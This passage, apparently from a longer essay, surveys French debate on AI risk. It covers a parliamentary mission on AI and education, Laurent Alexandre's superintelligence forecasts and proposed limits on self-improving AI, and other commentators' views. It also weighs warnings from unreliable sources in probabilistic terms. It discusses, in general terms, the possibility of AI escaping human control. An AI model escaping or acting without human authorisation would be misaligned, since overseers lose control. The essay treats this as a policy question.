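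Roger Chudeau, who chaired the mission, writes in his foreword that its work made it possible to escape a "sterile alternative" between apocalyptic fear of technology and blissful love of it. He recalls that some people it heard predicted the end of work or a transhumanist catastrophe, while others promised an enhanced humanity and a radiant future. He says most of the speakers rejected such caricatures, and he concludes that AI is a formidable tool that France must seize.

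His two extremes, fear and enthusiasm, are about whether people like technology, but Julia and Alexandre disagree about how capable the machines are and will become. Alexandre fits both extremes, since he calls AI the best teacher in the world and also thinks it may become a danger to us. So does Julia, who describes himself as an eternal optimist but thinks the industry's business model is unsound and worries about the electricity it uses. A deputy can't settle their disagreement by taking a position halfway between fear and enthusiasm, because the truth about the machines' capability could easily lie at one end.

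The mission's recommendations are sensible for the AI that exists today. Chudeau and Calvez want compulsory AI training for all students, regular certification of teachers' skills, and an "AI schoolbag" of approved tools for pupils and teachers. These proposals assume that young people will keep attending schools and universities, so Alexandre and Babeau evidently didn't persuade the mission on that point.

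### The "last-chance" election

By the autumn Alexandre was addressing voters as co-author of *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* ("AI, the last-chance presidential election"), which Buchet-Chastel published before the 2027 campaign. When Colombain interviewed him about the book in November, he repeated his forecast for 2027 and said the next president would be in office when superintelligence arrived. He complained that many politicians don't use AI and merely recite their advisers' notes. He wanted to replace ministers, prefects, ambassadors and heads of education authorities with people who understand the technology.

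A president could do much of this, because prefects and ambassadors serve at the government's discretion. Deciding who understands AI would be harder. LeCun understands it far better than Alexandre does and thinks the talk of danger is ridiculous. An official who had studied the subject for years might agree with him. If Alexandre counted such people as ignorant, he would be selecting officials for their opinions.

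Alexandre said that, from a rational point of view, AI could govern better than politicians do, but that letting it do so would be extremely dangerous. He called AI an intelligent species that could become far superior to humanity. He said people must think about what limits to impose on it, such as barring it from improving itself without control or taking decisions without human authorisation.

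This is very different from the brain enhancement he recommended in 2017. Some years later, he still doubted that anyone could slow AI down. He may well still believe in embryo selection, but a limit on AI could take effect much sooner.

It also fits the argument he gave Miailhe about a gradual handover of power. Someone who believed that argument would want people to stop handing over some decisions and would gain little from a higher IQ.

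Both limits would need a lot of work before they could become law. Suppose an AI company asks its model to find ways of training the next model faster. The model proposes a thousand changes to the code, and an engineer approves them all without reading them. A person has then authorised every change without controlling any of them. To prevent this, a law would have to say how much of the work a person must understand, and perhaps how fast the process may run. The rule about decisions has the opposite problem, because an email system decides thousands of times a minute which messages are spam, and no one wants to authorise each decision. The law would have to specify which decisions are serious enough to need authorisation.

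A French ban would bind Mistral but not a laboratory in California or China. Alexandre has always warned against this situation when discussing enhancement. France could press for a European rule that applied to any company selling in Europe, or for an agreement between the United States and China.

### What Copé shared with him

Alexandre had already tried to interest politicians in AI in 2019, with *L'IA va-t-elle aussi tuer la démocratie ?*. His co-author, Jean-François Copé, is the mayor of Meaux and a former leader of the main conservative party. Copé told Affiches Parisiennes that the book was meant to warn of a change comparable to the mastery of fire or the discovery of penicillin. He was astonished that President Macron had not mentioned AI in his letter to the French, which opened a national debate in response to the Yellow Vests. He thought AI should have structured that debate,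 because many people were wondering what would become of their jobs and their children.

Yet he thought that strong AI, which he defined as AI "endowed with affect", was very far from existing. He called this a disagreement with certain scientists and didn't mention his co-author.

In response to the alarm, he called for a national effort on the scale of the Apollo programme to make France an "AI nation" within ten years. He pointed out that Amazon alone spent 18 billion dollars a year on research, which he estimated was about twice the total for French public research. He argued that France could either become a customer of foreign companies and complain about the consequences, or make its own plans.

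So Alexandre and Copé agreed that AI was an emergency, although Copé did not expect anything like a machine with feelings. Copé's position was coherent, but his programme would have produced more AI, faster, and it contained nothing resembling the limits that Alexandre was asking for seven years later.

### Worried about control, with no interest in implants

A listener who distrusts Alexandre's views on eugenics does not have to choose Julia's reassurance over his alarm. Plenty of people in France take the loss of control over AI seriously, or at least refuse to rule it out, without wanting to enhance anybody. The deputies' own list covers part of this range, including the philosopher Éric Sadin, a long-standing critic of the digital industry, and the Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle, which opposes AI altogether. The list includes no institute that specialises in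 the safety of advanced AI, which is understandable for an inquiry into schools and culture.

Paul Jorion, a Belgian anthropologist who worked on AI at British Telecom in the late 1980s, accepts more of Alexandre's forecast than almost any other French-speaking intellectual. In *L'avènement de la singularité* (2024), he argues that the singularity has already arrived. His fears about work are similar to Alexandre's, but he draws very different conclusions about inequality. Alexandre rejects redistribution and wants to improve people's brains instead. Jorion has for years proposed taxing the machines that replace workers, through a tax named after the Swiss economist Sismondi. The proceeds would go towards making essential goods and services free.

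Daniel Andler, a philosopher who came to AI through Dreyfus, and Mehdi Khamassi, a cognitive scientist, say in a chapter for a book due in autumn 2026 that general AI may never come, but that this doesn't rule out systems much more powerful than today's. They think general AI would require autonomy, which they define as the ability to set goals and to choose and order the actions that lead to them. They expect the question of autonomy to return as engineers combine AI with robots, and they ask how anyone could assess the risks. Julia finds the absence of general intelligence reassuring, but Andler and Khamassi think it leaves the most important questions open. The deputies also heard Andler, who, unlike Julia and Alexandre, sent them a written contribution.

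The government's AI commission of 2024 gave officials mainly one side of the argument. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who has run technology companies, chaired it, and its members included LeCun, Mensch and Julia. It predicted neither mass unemployment nor an automatic acceleration of growth, and it recommended heavy public investment. Critics objected that it played down the loss of control. The presence of three sceptics doesn't prove the commission wrong, but Villani's mission had at least interviewed Stuart Russell six years earlier. The commission could easily have included someone who held Russell's views without sharing Alexandre's interest in extreme longevity.

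By late 2026 the warnings were also coming from people who had little in common with Alexandre politically. David Cormand, a Green member of the European Parliament, spoke of "an existential risk for our civilisation and our democracy" (Poussart, 2026, *il y a un risque existentiel pour notre civilisation et notre démocratie*), though he was using "existential" more loosely than AI researchers do. In December Laurence Devillers, who had dismissed talk of superintelligence as marketing a year before, told Public Sénat that without guardrails "we're heading for major risks" (Jourdin, 2026, *Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs*). She hadn't necessarily changed her mind, since she was already asking for stricter rules on chatbots when she called that talk marketing.

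### How much a bad record should count

Many people in France learned about AI risk from Alexandre, who also recommends brain implants, supports embryo selection and once predicted thousand-year lifespans. Whether a machine could escape human control depends on the machine and the people who build it, not on his other views. Still, it is natural for those views to influence how people judge his warnings.

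His record matters when we have only his word for something. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some AI danger is real, and then an alarmist warns about it. The alarmist would give this warning in 90% of cases where the danger was real and in 80% of cases where it wasn't. His warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 11%, because he would probably have given it even if the danger weren't real.

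The estimate doesn't fall below 10%. A warning from an unreliable source is still evidence of danger, though weak, so a scientist who becomes more relaxed about AI every time Alexandre speaks is making a mistake.

The same goes for reassurance. If an expert would reassure people in 90% of cases without danger and 80% of cases with it, his reassurance should lower a listener's estimated probability of danger from 10% to about 9%. A listener who heard both men would return to 10%, if neither man had influenced the other, and would have to look at the arguments and evidence to refine that estimate.

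We can check arguments ourselves. Alexandre's point about gradually handing over power would be no better or worse if Russell had made it, and the same is true of Julia's point about AI companies selling below cost. But most listeners can't check figures and dates, so it is fair to ask whether the speaker's earlier ones were right.

Alexandre's predictions about the speed of change were mostly bad. His medical promises also attached early dates to dramatic changes, so they are relevant here, unlike his opinion of IVF. There is therefore reason to be wary when he gives dates such as 2027, but less reason to doubt his more limited claim that AI is improving quickly.

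Julia's weakness is that he makes absolute predictions. In January 2019, *L’intelligence artificielle n’existe pas et la voiture autonome n’existera jamais* (Colombain, 2019) reported his prediction that the self-driving car would never exist. Less than two years later Waymo, a sister company of Google, was offering the public driverless rides in Phoenix, and it has since expanded to several other American cities. If Julia meant a car that could drive itself anywhere, in any weather, nobody has built one and he may yet be right. But a reader of the 2019 headline would not have expected to book a driverless taxi in 2020. Interstices, a website about computing research, describes him as a specialist in autonomous cars, so this was a forecast in his own field. It is a good reason to be careful when he says that an AI better than humans at everything is ridiculous, although it is not evidence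 of when such a system might arrive.
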